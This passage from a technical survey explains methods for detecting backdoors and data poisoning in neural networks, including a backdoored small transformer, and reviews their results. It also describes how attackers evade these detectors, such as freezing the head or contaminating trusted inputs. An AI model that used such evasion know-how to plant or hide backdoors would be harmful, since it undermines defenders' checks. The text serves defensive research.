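For ε = 0.05, the squared distance must be 6σ²/0.05 = 120σ², so the means must be about 11σ apart. For ε = 0.01, they must be about 24.5σ apart. The distance must be larger when poisoned examples are rarer because they add less variance and because the threshold must exclude a larger share of the clean examples.

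The proof first shows that the direction of greatest variance must lie close to Δ, the vector between the two groups' means. Mixing the groups adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² along Δ. With ε = 0.05 and the required distance, this is 5.7σ², well above the σ² that either group can contribute in any direction. The proof then uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how many points can lie far from a distribution's mean. Because the inequality holds for every distribution, the lemma requires more distance between the means than well-behaved data need.

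Gaussian clouds can be separated at a much smaller distance than the lemma requires. In the earlier example with S = 1.5, noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction, π = 0.01 and a trigger of strength 4.1, the examples labelled −1 form a clean cloud and a poisoned cloud. Their centres are √(3² + 4.1²) ≈ 5.1 standard deviations apart, while the lemma would require 24.6. With unlimited data, v points exactly along the line between the centres, and a threshold of 2.6 standard deviations from the mean flags more than 99% of the poisoned points and fewer than 1% of the clean ones. Since clean points outnumber poisoned ones by 100 to 1, about half of the flagged points would still be clean.

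The outlier score works on these raw inputs only because the noise is small in every direction. The poison raises the variance along the line between the centres only from 1 to 1.25. If the noise had a variance above 1.25 in any direction at right angles to that line, v would point along the noisiest direction instead, and the score would contain no information about the trigger. Photographs vary greatly in many directions unrelated to a trigger, and when Tran and colleagues computed the score directly from pixels, it failed to find the poison. The method therefore depends on training to increase the distance between the groups relative to their spread.

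### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Tran and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Each attack added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. The trigger was either a single pixel, an X or an L, with a chosen colour and position. They used the representation from the second-to-last block of a standard image network because that layer gave the best results on average, though many of the network's later layers also worked.

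The singular values measure how far the representations spread along each main direction. Adding planes labelled as birds raised the top singular value of the bird class from 1194 to 1613, and adding cars labelled as cats raised the cat class's from 1017 to 1884. In both cases the second singular value after poisoning was close to the original top value (1207 for birds and 1031 for cats). The poison had apparently created a new main direction and moved the old one into second place.

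Tran and colleagues also report how far the poison shifted each class's average. With 500 poisoned images, their figures imply that the poisoned and clean means were about 4σ apart for the birds and 5.6σ for the cats. Here σ is the spread of the clean images along their most variable direction. The lemma would require 8.1σ, so its guarantee did not cover these attacks.

The filter nevertheless worked well. For each of 18 backdoors with 500 poisoned images, it left at most 7 of those images in the training data. At both poison levels, the retrained networks gave triggered images the target label at a rate within 1.5 percentage points of that of a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on clean test images stayed between 92% and 93%.

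With 250 poisoned images, the filter worked better when the network had learned the trigger well. When the attack success rate was 95% or more, at most one poisoned image survived. In the worst case, 57 of the 250 survived, and the attack success rate had been only 74%. This fits the amplification argument, since a network that has only partly learned a trigger should amplify it less. The filter therefore misses the most poisoned images when the backdoor is weak, which limits the damage.

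### Where the two methods have failed since

The 2018 experiments used simple triggers and moderate amounts of poisoned data, and both methods have performed worse in later tests. Researchers now use them mainly as baselines for newer methods.

One difficulty is choosing which layer to examine. Chen and colleagues got their best MNIST results from the last hidden layer, but *FLARE* (2024) found no layer that works for every attack. Under one patch-trigger attack in which every class was a source class, poisoned and clean examples were separate in the sixth and tenth layers but closer together in deeper ones. Under an attack that warps the image slightly, most layers showed no clear separation.

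Neural collapse may explain why a late layer can be a poor choice for detecting poison. As the training error approaches zero, a network tends to draw all the examples of a class towards one point in its last layer. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) reports something similar for poison in a two-class experiment on CIFAR-10. The poisoned images were indistinguishable from their source class in a plot of the raw inputs, but in the second-to-last layer they had gathered towards the mean of the target class. On MNIST, by contrast, Chen and colleagues had found poisoned images near their source class. If the collapse were complete, poisoned and clean examples with the same label would coincide, and clustering that layer's activations could not separate them.

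Both methods also need poisoned examples to be a minority within their label. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, reran both methods on small networks with a white square as the trigger. On CIFAR-10, activation clustering caught 92% of the poisoned images when they made up 1% of the whole training set, and 96% when they made up 5%. At 10% it caught none, though the attack success rate was 97%. The outlier score did little better than chance, ranking a poisoned image above a clean one 54.5% of the time.

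The cause is probably the proportion of poison in the target class. All the poison goes to one of ten equal classes, so when 10% of the training set is poisoned, half of the target class is poison. Tamang's version of clustering ignores any cluster that holds more than 35% of a class, so it would have missed the poison even if 2-means had isolated it perfectly. Tamang does not explain why the outlier score failed, but the score's formula suggests a reason. When a class is half poison, its average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, so both are equally far from it. Squaring removes the sign that would distinguish them, so their scores are alike however far apart the groups are. The lemma excludes this case by requiring ε to be below one half.

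Activation clustering also raised false alarms in two of Tamang's five training runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, flagging 3% or more of the images in each. The other three runs, which differed only in random seed, produced no false alarms.

Spectral signatures are also sensitive to their settings. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested them on models that process computer code and found that the usual settings were not the best in two-thirds of the attack scenarios. In one scenario, the usual settings left the attack success rate at 100%, while other settings reduced it to 4.3%. No setting was best in every scenario. The researchers also object that a defender can rarely supply the limit on ε, because that requires knowing roughly how much of the data is poisoned.

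The argument for a common direction fails if the poisoned examples do not share a trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested spectral signatures on such examples. Even with 20% of the data poisoned, the best F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, was 0.34 out of 1. The result shows how much the method relies on the trigger, although such attacks are not backdoors in the usual sense.

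Newer detectors do much better on the same task. *SCR* (2026) describes one that compares examples with a clean reference. On three collections of photographs, it found at least 98% of the poisoned examples in every setting tested, with an average false alarm rate below 2%. Each rival detector in the comparison failed against at least one attack on each collection. The general idea that poison stands out therefore remains useful, even though newer detectors have surpassed the first two procedures based on it. Unlike those procedures, *SCR*'s detector needs clean reference data.

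### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both examine training data. A defender who receives only a finished network can instead use mechanistic anomaly detection, which examines new inputs as they arrive to check whether the network is processing them in an unusual way.

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. The goal is to detect when a model handles an input unusually, whether or not the input itself looks strange. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show. The model may predict the same picture of a diamond because the diamond is still in its vault or because a thief has tampered with the cameras.

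A backdoor is a convenient test case because it gives a network two known mechanisms for producing the same answer. Recognising a triggered input is also easier than deciding whether a network contains a backdoor at all, because someone inspecting a network "at rest" has to work without the trigger.

Erik's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the task as sorting untrusted inputs into normal and anomalous, given a network and a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour counts as normal. An anomalous mechanism has no generally accepted formal definition, and in practice many detectors look for unusual activations instead.

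Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, describe the basic recipe. They run the trusted inputs through the network and compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of the activations in each layer. For a new input with activations x, they compute the Mahalanobis distance

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance from the mean after rescaling the data to vary equally in every direction. If trusted activations have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a shift of 0.5 counts as 0.5 along the first and as 5 along the second. The detector flags inputs whose distance is large. It needs no examples of anomalies, as *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) showed by applying the same formula to the outputs of small classifiers attached to each layer.

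In the theory of the quadratic neuron, the quantity αT determines how easily the neuron learns a trigger. It is also the Mahalanobis distance that the trigger moves an input, so what makes a trigger easy to learn also makes it stand out in raw input space.

In many dimensions, however, the trigger can be too small to stand out from the noise. A detector can flag points by their distance from the clean cloud whose label the attacker wants, with a threshold that raises a false alarm on 1% of clean points. In the plane, this rule detects about 98% of the triggered points of strength 4.1. In 784 dimensions with equal noise in each, it detects only about 5%, because a clean point's squared distance averages 784, with a standard deviation of about 40, and a triggered point's shift from the cloud adds only 26. Measuring distance between activations instead can help if the network has amplified the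 trigger or discarded much of the irrelevant variation.

The detector can run online, checking each input as it arrives, or offline, on a whole batch. With a batch, it can look for a group of inputs that are unusual in the same way. Johnston and colleagues do this with a score adapted from SPECTRE, a successor to spectral signatures. Their detectors worked well on some language models and tasks but not on others.

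Some newer methods don't use activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a network's weights and record how its loss on each input responds. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. An input whose loss does not move with that of any trusted input is suspect. On a benchmark of backdoored image networks, this method scored 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines blocked attacks with preserved accuracy, against 0.83 for the best existing defence. It needs more compute, and Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from an activation-based detector that needs less.

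### What the defender has to supply

The three approaches based on activations make different demands:

| Method | Data needed | Other requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | All the training data, none of it trusted | Retraining, or a limit on the contamination, to judge the clusters | Suspicious clusters |
| Spectral signatures | All the training data, none of it trusted | An upper limit on ε | A fixed number of examples to remove per label |
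| Mahalanobis distance | Trusted inputs, no training data | A threshold, for example one that flags 5% of trusted inputs | A score for each new input |

All three also need access to the network's activations, which rules out a defender who can only send queries to somebody else's network.

Trusted inputs are harder to obtain than they appear from the table. Keenan and colleagues point out that the defender has to trust the mechanism behind each output as well as the output itself. A few triggered inputs among the trusted ones can seriously weaken a Mahalanobis detector, because they add variance along the trigger's direction and the detector's formula then gives that direction less weight. The spectral signatures method relies on this same extra variance to detect poison. Suppose triggered inputs lie 10 standard deviations from the clean ones. If they make up 5% of the trusted set, the variance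 along the trigger's direction rises from 1 to 5.75, and a triggered input's distance along it falls from 10 to about 4. At that level of contamination, the distance cannot exceed 4.4, however strongly the network has amplified the trigger.

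## The case that a backdoored network uses its neurons differently

Activation clustering and related methods pick out individual examples that look unusual, but a defender who has to accept or reject a finished network needs to judge the whole network. One approach is based on the idea that a backdoor takes up some of the neurons' capacity, so a backdoored network should use its neurons differently from a clean network trained for the same task.

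Bajcsy and colleagues gave the simplest version of this idea in a study from NIST, the American standards agency. They expected a backdoored network to use more of its capacity, which they measured by counting the on-off patterns of its neurons.

### Counting layer states

A neuron is on for a given input if its output is positive, and off otherwise. The on-off pattern of all the neurons in a layer is the layer state. A layer with k neurons has n = 2ᵏ possible states, so two neurons have four states (00, 01, 10 and 11) and eight neurons have 256.

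Measuring how a class uses a layer takes three steps:

1. Run the inputs through the network and record the layer's state for each one.
2. For each class, work out the share qᵢ of its inputs that produce state i. These shares form a histogram.
3. Compare the histogram with an even spread over the available states.

The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ), where qᵢ is the share of state i in the histogram and pᵢ is its share in the reference distribution. If the reference is uniform over all n states, the divergence equals log₂ n minus the histogram's entropy, −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ. The divergence is then zero when the class uses every state equally, and it grows as the class is concentrated in fewer states. Bajcsy and colleagues call this divergence the layer's inefficiency.

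A layer of two neurons has four possible states here. Suppose that in a clean network, 70% of a class's inputs produce the first state, 30% the second, and none the other two. The entropy is 0.88 bits, so the divergence is 2 − 0.88 = 1.12 bits. In a backdoored network, some inputs might now produce the third state, changing the shares to 65%, 25%, 10% and 0%. The entropy then rises to 1.24 bits and the divergence falls to 0.76 bits.

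The NIST formula differs slightly, because it reserves an equal part of the states for each class. With m classes, the reference share of a state is m/n instead of 1/n, and the measure becomes

D̂ = Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ − log₂(m/n),

where the sum covers only the states that occur. With two classes, this lowers both values in the example by one bit, to 0.12 and −0.24, and leaves the gap between them unchanged. A true Kullback-Leibler divergence cannot be negative, but D̂ can be, because a class may spread over more states than the formula reserves for it. Bajcsy and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the layer has too few neurons to keep the classes apart.

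Backdoors are one of several things that change D̂. The team confirmed that it falls when the data are noisier and rises when a layer has more neurons. A defender can therefore learn little from a single value without knowing what a clean network of the same design would give on the same task.

### Backdoors among coloured dots

The NIST web page trains networks to separate orange dots from blue ones in four patterns. The published version of the study, *Designing Trojan Detectors in Neural Networks Using Interactive Simulations* (2021), lists nine ways of planting a backdoor in them:

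| Dot pattern | Planted regions |
|---|---|
| Disc inside a ring | One orange disc, in two sizes |
| Four squares, with diagonal pairs sharing a colour | One orange square (two versions), one blue square, or two orange squares |
| Two Gaussian clouds | One disc in each class |
| Two intertwined spirals | Four orange stretches, or four stretches in each class |

The trigger here is a location in the plane, an orange disc inside the blue region. Any blue dot that falls in the disc activates the backdoor.

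For the detection experiments, the networks had six hidden layers of eight neurons. Each class has 128 of a layer's 256 states reserved for it, so D̂ can reach 7 bits. Bajcsy and colleagues trained one network on the unaltered pattern and another on the poisoned one, then computed for each layer and class

Δ = D̂(clean network) − D̂(backdoored network).

A positive Δ means that the backdoored network spreads the class more evenly over the states, as the hypothesis predicts. With an orange disc planted among the blue dots, Δ was above 0.454 bits for the blue class in every layer, but below −0.702 for the orange class. The backdoored network therefore used its neurons more fully for the source class, as predicted, but less fully for the target class. The team takes these opposite signs to indicate that the backdoor makes the network classify blue dots as orange. When the disc was 2.25 times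 as large, the differences grew by a similar factor (2.37 for blue and 2.24 for orange).

Some of these differences are no larger than the variation between ordinary training runs. When the team retrained a network from new random weights, D̂ varied with a standard deviation of up to about 0.46 bits. If two networks vary independently by that much, the difference between their D̂ values has a standard deviation of about 0.65 bits, so the smallest values of Δ are only around one standard deviation from zero, though the larger disc gives a clearer signal. Δ had the same sign in all six layers, but this adds only a little evidence because the layers of one network are not independent.

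When each spiral had four planted stretches, Δ was much smaller, with minimum values of −0.034 for blue and 0.035 for orange. The team inferred that the backdoor probably affected both classes, but two clean networks could easily differ by that much. The study compares individual pairs of networks and reports no detection rate.

### Whether the counts included triggered inputs

Bajcsy and colleagues computed the differences on dot patterns without planted dots, but some of these "clean" dots probably acted as triggered inputs. An unaltered blue dot can lie inside the planted region, and the backdoored network will tend to call it orange. The team expected the backdoored network to misclassify some dots in the unaltered pattern, which supports this explanation. Their results therefore may not show that the method works without triggered inputs.

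A defender with a real image classifier would have no such dots, because clean photographs of stop signs do not have yellow squares on them. Suppose the third state in the two-neuron example comes only from triggered inputs. Without those inputs, the remaining shares are 0.72 and 0.28, and the divergence is 1.15 bits, almost the same as the clean network's 1.12. The signal disappears unless the backdoor also changes how the network processes clean inputs.

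The detector also needs a clean counterpart of the suspect network, and a defender who can train one has little reason to use the suspect network. Bajcsy and colleagues suggest instead collecting the divergences from all layers of many networks, grouping similar networks together and identifying the clean group, but they did not test this.

### A trigger that lowered neuron use

In a follow-up, Reese and colleagues studied four of TrojAI's traffic-sign classifiers, each with 101 layers. One was clean, and the other three had one or two triggers each, either coloured polygons or photo filters. This time the researchers counted triggered images.

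Layer states are harder to count in networks of this size. A layer with 64 channels has 2⁶⁴ possible on-off patterns at each position in the image, so the researchers treated each of the layer's 56 × 56 positions as a separate observation. For one class, 2,500 images gave 7.8 million observations but 5.4 million different states, so each state occurred about 1.5 times on average. A histogram that sparse depends heavily on the number of images used.

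Utilisation here means the entropy of the states divided by its maximum. Some ranges of utilisation occurred in all three backdoored networks but not in the clean one. This could be a coincidence, since there was only one clean network and each network had learned a different random selection of signs.

Contrary to the hypothesis, one trigger, the Kelvin filter, reduced utilisation in the network's first processing steps by about 10 points. The researchers explain that the filter, which shifts a photograph towards earth tones, makes colours more alike, so the images produce fewer distinct states. But they compared filtered images with unfiltered ones, and the filter alone might have caused a similar drop in a clean network. A detector of this type would have to check for both unusually high and unusually low utilisation, and separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of the trigger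 on the image.

### Tracing a trigger through a small transformer

Lamparth and Reuel trained a three-layer transformer on made-up word sequences. With 338,000 parameters, it is small enough to examine part by part. Each layer has an attention module, which passes information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word's position separately.

Lamparth and Reuel gave the network pairs of words and recorded its hidden state (its internal representation) at the second word, after the first MLP. In a version of the data that also included neutral words, the positive, negative and neutral pairs each formed a cluster. Pairs containing the trigger formed a separate cluster, even though the trigger is itself a positive word. They did not form one in a network without a backdoor. Lamparth and Reuel plotted the hidden states along two directions chosen using only trigger-free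 pairs, so the plot was not designed to make the trigger stand out.

To find out which modules the backdoor needs, they replaced one module's output at a time with its average over trigger-free inputs. They then gave the network a positive word followed by the trigger and counted the negative words among its ten most likely next words:

| Module averaged out | Two kinds of word | Three kinds of word |
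|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 23% |
| Any one of the three MLPs | 0% | 0% |
| Attention, layer 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Attention, layer 2 | 44% | 63% |
| Attention, layer 3 | 8% | 50% |

Averaging out any MLP removed the backdoor behaviour completely. Averaging out the first attention module did too, but it also made the network's output incoherent, so we can learn little about the backdoor from that result.

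A module can be necessary for the backdoor without producing the switch from positive to negative. Lamparth and Reuel also converted each module's output directly into word predictions. At the trigger word, the first MLP favoured only negative words, the second only positive words, and the third mostly negative words. Replacing the second MLP's output with its average still removed the backdoor, perhaps because the third MLP depends on that output.

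They then replaced the whole first MLP with a function that keeps a single direction a of the representation:

f(h) = σ(a · h)a.

Here h is the hidden state and σ is the only adjustable number. Setting σ to the value that restored the backdoor's original strength of 35% also left the network's responses to the other word pairs nearly unchanged. Reducing σ to 60% of that value switched the backdoor off, but the network still followed negative words with negative words. One direction was therefore enough to carry this backdoor through the first MLP, although the replacement made the network worse at predicting words in general.

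The main objection to using these findings for detection is that Lamparth and Reuel knew the trigger. They used it to find the cluster and to measure the effect of removing each module. They reply that, for the single-direction replacement, the analyst doesn't need to know the trigger as long as it is present somewhere in the data. This would help someone who has the poisoned training set, but not someone who has only the network and clean inputs.

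A backdoor also does not have to depend on the MLPs. When Lamparth and Reuel froze the MLPs during the poisoned training, the network still learned a backdoor, though learning took 50% longer and the backdoor was 60% weaker. In a language model with 355 million parameters, replacing the output of a single early MLP with its average usually weakened the backdoor without removing it.

### Loops of correlated neurons

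Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, examine which neurons are active together. They expected a backdoor to create a shortcut, in which a neuron in an early layer can detect a simple trigger and strongly influence the network's answer. The activations of neurons near the input and near the output should then rise and fall together.

The method computes the correlation ρ between every pair of neurons over a set of inputs and defines the distance between them as 1 − ρ. It then gradually raises a threshold from zero. When the threshold reaches the distance between two neurons, the method joins them with a line, and when three neurons are all joined, it fills in the triangle between them. As the threshold rises, separate groups of neurons merge, and loops form and later fill in. A loop's persistence is the difference between the threshold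 at which it forms and the threshold at which it fills in.

For example, four neurons arranged in a square might have a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours and 0.3 across the diagonals. The four sides appear at a threshold of 0.4 and form a loop. The diagonals appear at 0.7 and divide the square into triangles, which fill the loop, so the loop's persistence is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

Zheng and colleagues first compared 70 clean and 70 backdoored image networks, all trained on MNIST, using inputs that included triggered images. Neurons in the backdoored networks were more strongly correlated on average, so groups of them merged at lower thresholds. The most persistent loop also tended to last longer in these networks and often included a line between an early and a late layer. Both differences were statistically significant. However, only about 10 of the 70 backdoored networks had clearly longer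 shortcuts, so the explanation fits some of them better than others.

They also proved that the difference can occur on artificial data by constructing a clean and a backdoored network for a mixture of Gaussian clouds. Each network has two hidden layers of four neurons, and the two networks' loops differ greatly in when they appear and disappear. The proof shows only that such a pair exists, so other backdoored networks might look like clean ones. The calculation also uses inputs from the clouds that contain the trigger.

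The practical detector does not need triggered inputs. It takes a few clean images and changes one pixel or small patch at a time to produce many slightly different inputs. It then computes 12 numbers from the resulting groups and loops. A small classifier, trained on networks known to be clean or backdoored, uses these numbers to predict whether the suspect network is backdoored. The changes presumably work because some stimulate the neurons that respond to the trigger. The backdoored and clean networks still differed significantly on these inputs.

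To test the detector, Zheng and colleagues trained several sets of networks, half of them with backdoors, so guessing would be right half the time:

| Networks | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|
| MNIST, small five-layer design | 85% |
| MNIST, 18-layer design | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 18-layer design | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 121-layer design | 84% |

On the MNIST networks, a classifier given the correlations directly was right less than 60% of the time, so the loops and groups made a real difference. The four competing methods, including this classifier, were right between 50% and 71% of the time on those networks.

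The detector was less consistent on the first round of TrojAI's traffic-sign networks, judging 77% of the networks correctly for one design but only 62% for another, about the same as the best competitor. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the number of triangles grows with the cube of the number of neurons. With 1,496 neurons there are about 557 million triangles, and the calculation took half a minute on average. A complete calculation for ten times as many neurons would involve a thousand times as many triangles.

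### Random vectors in the final layers

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, HTell, which tests only the network's head, the final layers that turn an internal representation into class scores. HTell feeds the head random vectors, which do not correspond to any image, and records the probability the head assigns to each class. If the average probability of one class exceeds a threshold, HTell labels the network as backdoored and that class as the target.

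In the simplest head, the score for class i is wᵢ · h + bᵢ, where h is the representation, wᵢ is a vector of weights and bᵢ is a constant. If a backdoor works on inputs from every class, adding the trigger to any of them must make the target class's score the highest. Yu and colleagues argue that training achieves this partly by increasing the target's weights or its constant, which enlarges the region of representations that the head assigns to the target. Random vectors then fall into that region more often.

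The effect on the weights can be small. For many networks, each coordinate of the random vector lies between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. If the representation has 512 coordinates and training raises each of the target's weights by 0.01, the target's average score rises by 0.5 × 512 × 0.01 = 2.56. That multiplies the odds of the target against any other class by about 13.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean image classifiers, covering several designs and many kinds of attack. It detected 99.03% of the backdoored networks and raised false alarms on 2.11% of the clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per network. It made no errors on the 20 backdoored and 20 clean MNIST networks. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with networks of three sizes, it detected all 48 backdoored networks when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training data, but 43 of 48 at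 1%.

Some attacks do not favour a single class. In an all-to-all attack, for instance, the trigger changes every class into a different one, so no class needs an enlarged region. For these attacks, Yu and colleagues compare all of the head's average responses with those of clean networks. This version detected at least 45 of 50 backdoored networks for every design they tested.

An attacker who knows about the method can avoid it by training a clean network, freezing its head and then training only the earlier layers on poisoned data. This reduced the detection rate to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Yu and colleagues respond by feeding the random vectors in one block earlier, which raised the detection rates to 92.1% and 89.3%. They give no false alarm rate for this change, and an attacker could presumably freeze that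 block as well. Freezing more blocks leaves fewer layers to learn the trigger, which might weaken the backdoor, but they did not test by how much.

### Inputs and reference networks

The four approaches need very different things from the defender:

| Approach | Inputs | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-state histograms | Clean inputs, probably including some that activate the backdoor | A clean network trained on the same task |
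| Averaging out modules | Clean and triggered inputs | None |
| Topological detection | A few clean images | Clean and backdoored networks, labelled as such |
| Random probing | None | 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks, to choose settings for each design |

The method that Yu and colleagues call data-free needs no data to test the suspect network, but it does need data to train the 570 reference networks. They also acknowledge that finding good settings for a new design can be difficult. Topological detection has a similar weakness because its classifier learns from networks that share the suspect network's design and task.

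Yu and colleagues offer a partial answer for a defender who has many networks of one design but does not know which are clean. The defender can rank the networks by their highest average class probability and inspect the top-ranked ones first, instead of applying a fixed threshold. In collections with 10 to 100 backdoored networks for every 100 clean ones, this ranking put most of the backdoored networks near the top.

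A ranking is also useful when backdoors are rare. If one network in a thousand has a backdoor, a detector with the rates Yu and colleagues report would flag about 21 clean networks for every backdoored one, so the defender would need another test to check each alarm.

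## The case for reconstructing the trigger or reading the weights

A reconstructed trigger can serve as that second test. The defender pastes it onto clean images and counts how many the network now assigns to the suspected class. A high count is direct evidence of a hidden rule, unlike unusual activations, which noisy data, a wider layer or a different random seed can also produce.

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) considered looking for backdoors in a network's internal activations but decided against it, because activations were still hard to interpret and a rule of thumb that works for one network may fail for another. They searched for the trigger instead, which requires the trained network and some clean images but not the training data. Other researchers examine the weights, which requires neither images nor training data.

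### Why a backdoored class is easy to reach

Suppose three classes lie at 0, 5 and 10 on a line, and a network draws its boundaries halfway between them. To get every input classified as the first class, someone would have to move the inputs at 10 by more than 7.5. An attacker then plants a backdoor that assigns the first class to any input raised by 2 along a second axis, which the clean data never use. With the backdoor, a change of 2 is enough for inputs from every class.

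Let δₜ be the size of the smallest change that makes the network assign all inputs to class t. If a trigger of size |T| does this, then δₜ ≤ |T|. Attackers prefer small triggers because people might notice large ones, so Wang, Yao and colleagues expect δₜ to be much smaller for the target class than for any other. The inequality holds for any such trigger, but the gap between classes depends on the attacker choosing a small one.

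### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small δₜ in four steps:

1. The defender picks a class t and describes a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. Applying the trigger turns a pixel x into (1 − m)x + mΔ, so a mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it.
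2. An optimiser adjusts m and Δ to minimise the classification loss for class t plus λ|m|, where |m| is the sum of the mask values. The first term rewards triggers that send clean images to class t, and the second penalises large masks. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the trigger still works on more than 99% of the images.
3. The defender repeats the search for every class and records each final mask size.
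4. An outlier test checks whether any class has an unusually small mask.

The outlier test measures how far each mask size is from the median, then divides that distance by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. The result, called the anomaly index, is comparable to a number of standard deviations. Suppose five classes have mask sizes of 15, 60, 70, 75 and 90. The median size is 70, and the distances from it are 55, 10, 0, 5 and 20, which have a median of 10. The smallest mask therefore has an anomaly index of 55/(1.4826 × 10) ≈ 3.7. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

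Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that classified digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts were below 2. In four of the six, the test flagged only the true target class. In a network that recognised 1,283 people, it also flagged 23 classes that were not targets. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 2 would flag about 29 of 1,283 clean classes by chance. These false alarms are therefore unsurprising, although the clean version of the same network raised none.

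The search runs once per class, so the full scan of the 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours. Stopping most searches early and completing only the promising ones, plus a random sample for comparison, cut this to 1.3 hours.

### How closely the result matches the attacker's trigger

The search returns the smallest trigger it can find, which may differ from the one the attacker used:

| Network | Size of attacker's trigger | Size of reconstructed mask |
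|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, square trigger designed around neurons | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, watermark trigger designed around neurons | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four networks, the attacker used a white square, and the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place. In the last two, the attacker designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, and the search found a much smaller pattern elsewhere in the image that had a similar effect. A reconstructed trigger therefore shows that the network has a shortcut to the target class, but it doesn't reliably show what the attacker's trigger looks like.

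Reconstructing the trigger is still useful for repair. Wang, Yao and colleagues pasted reconstructed triggers onto a fifth of a set of clean images, kept the correct labels, and trained each network on the full set for one pass. The attack success rate of the original triggers fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7%. The same training without the reconstructed triggers left the rate above 93% in all four networks with white-square triggers.

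A defender can also use a reconstructed trigger to make triggered inputs, which many activation-based methods lack. The team found the neurons that responded most to the reconstructed trigger and rejected any input that strongly activated them. With a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered images in the white-square networks. In the two networks with neuron-based triggers, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%.

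### Triggers that the search misses

If the trigger is large, the target class's mask is no longer an outlier. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, Neural Cleanse stopped detecting the backdoor once the square trigger grew beyond 14 by 14, or 19% of the image. The limit depends on how large a mask is needed to make the model predict an ordinary class. On a model that distinguished 1,283 faces, the method still detected a trigger that covered 39% of the image.

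Planting many backdoors has a similar effect, because the outlier test assumes that most classes are clean. With 43 traffic-sign classes, detection became unreliable when more than eight were targets. The searches still recovered every trigger, and each target class had a smaller mask than any clean class, so a person inspecting the masks might have noticed the backdoors that the test missed.

A trigger that works on only one source class can also escape detection, because no single small change makes the network classify inputs from every other class as the target. The defender can instead search every pair of source and target classes, but with 43 classes of sign there are 1,806 pairs. Wang, Yao and colleagues detected one such backdoor on MNIST by searching pairs.

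A search for a mask and pattern can't find every kind of trigger. Photo filters, which TrojAI used as triggers, change every pixel by an amount that depends on the image, so no single pattern under a small mask reproduces them. Reese and colleagues describe two later methods that search more widely. FeatureRE also looks for triggers in the network's internal representations, and UNICORN learns a transformation of the image, for instance into its frequencies, along with the mask and pattern. FeatureRE judged 93% of networks correctly in tests that included an image-warping attack. Attackers can also make the search harder. GRASP, an attack that TrojAI researchers developed, changes how fast the network's output varies near triggered inputs and defeats searches that follow gradients.

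Reconstruction can also raise false alarms, since a clean network can have a small trigger that nobody planted. Ex-Ray is meant to filter these out by finding the neurons that distinguish two classes in clean images. If the reconstructed trigger acts mainly through the same neurons, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Reese and colleagues report that Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

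Someone who can only query a network cannot use its gradients to search for a trigger. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a method for this case, DeBackdoor, by Popovic and colleagues. It tries patches, shapes and blended patterns as triggers and keeps adjusting those that come closest to a successful attack. It needs clean samples amounting to less than 1% of the training set, and it detected backdoors almost perfectly in its creators' experiments. It could presumably miss a trigger outside the families it tries.

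### A signature in the final layer

Reading the weights avoids the search altogether. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, look only at the final layer, where each class i has a row of weights wᵢ that multiplies the internal representation h. A training step on one example changes the row by

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(yᵢ − pᵢ)h,

where η is the step size, yᵢ is 1 for the example's label and 0 for every other class, and pᵢ is the probability the network gave to class i. In most image networks, the numbers in h cannot be negative. An example therefore raises the weights of its own label and lowers those of the other classes.

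In a clean network, only examples of class i raise the weights in that class's row of the head. If the trigger works on every class, poisoned examples from all the other classes also raise the target's row. These examples still carry many of their original features, so the row's average weight should be unusually high. Yu and colleagues detect the same kind of bias by randomly probing the head.

To test for this, Fields and colleagues average each row and compute

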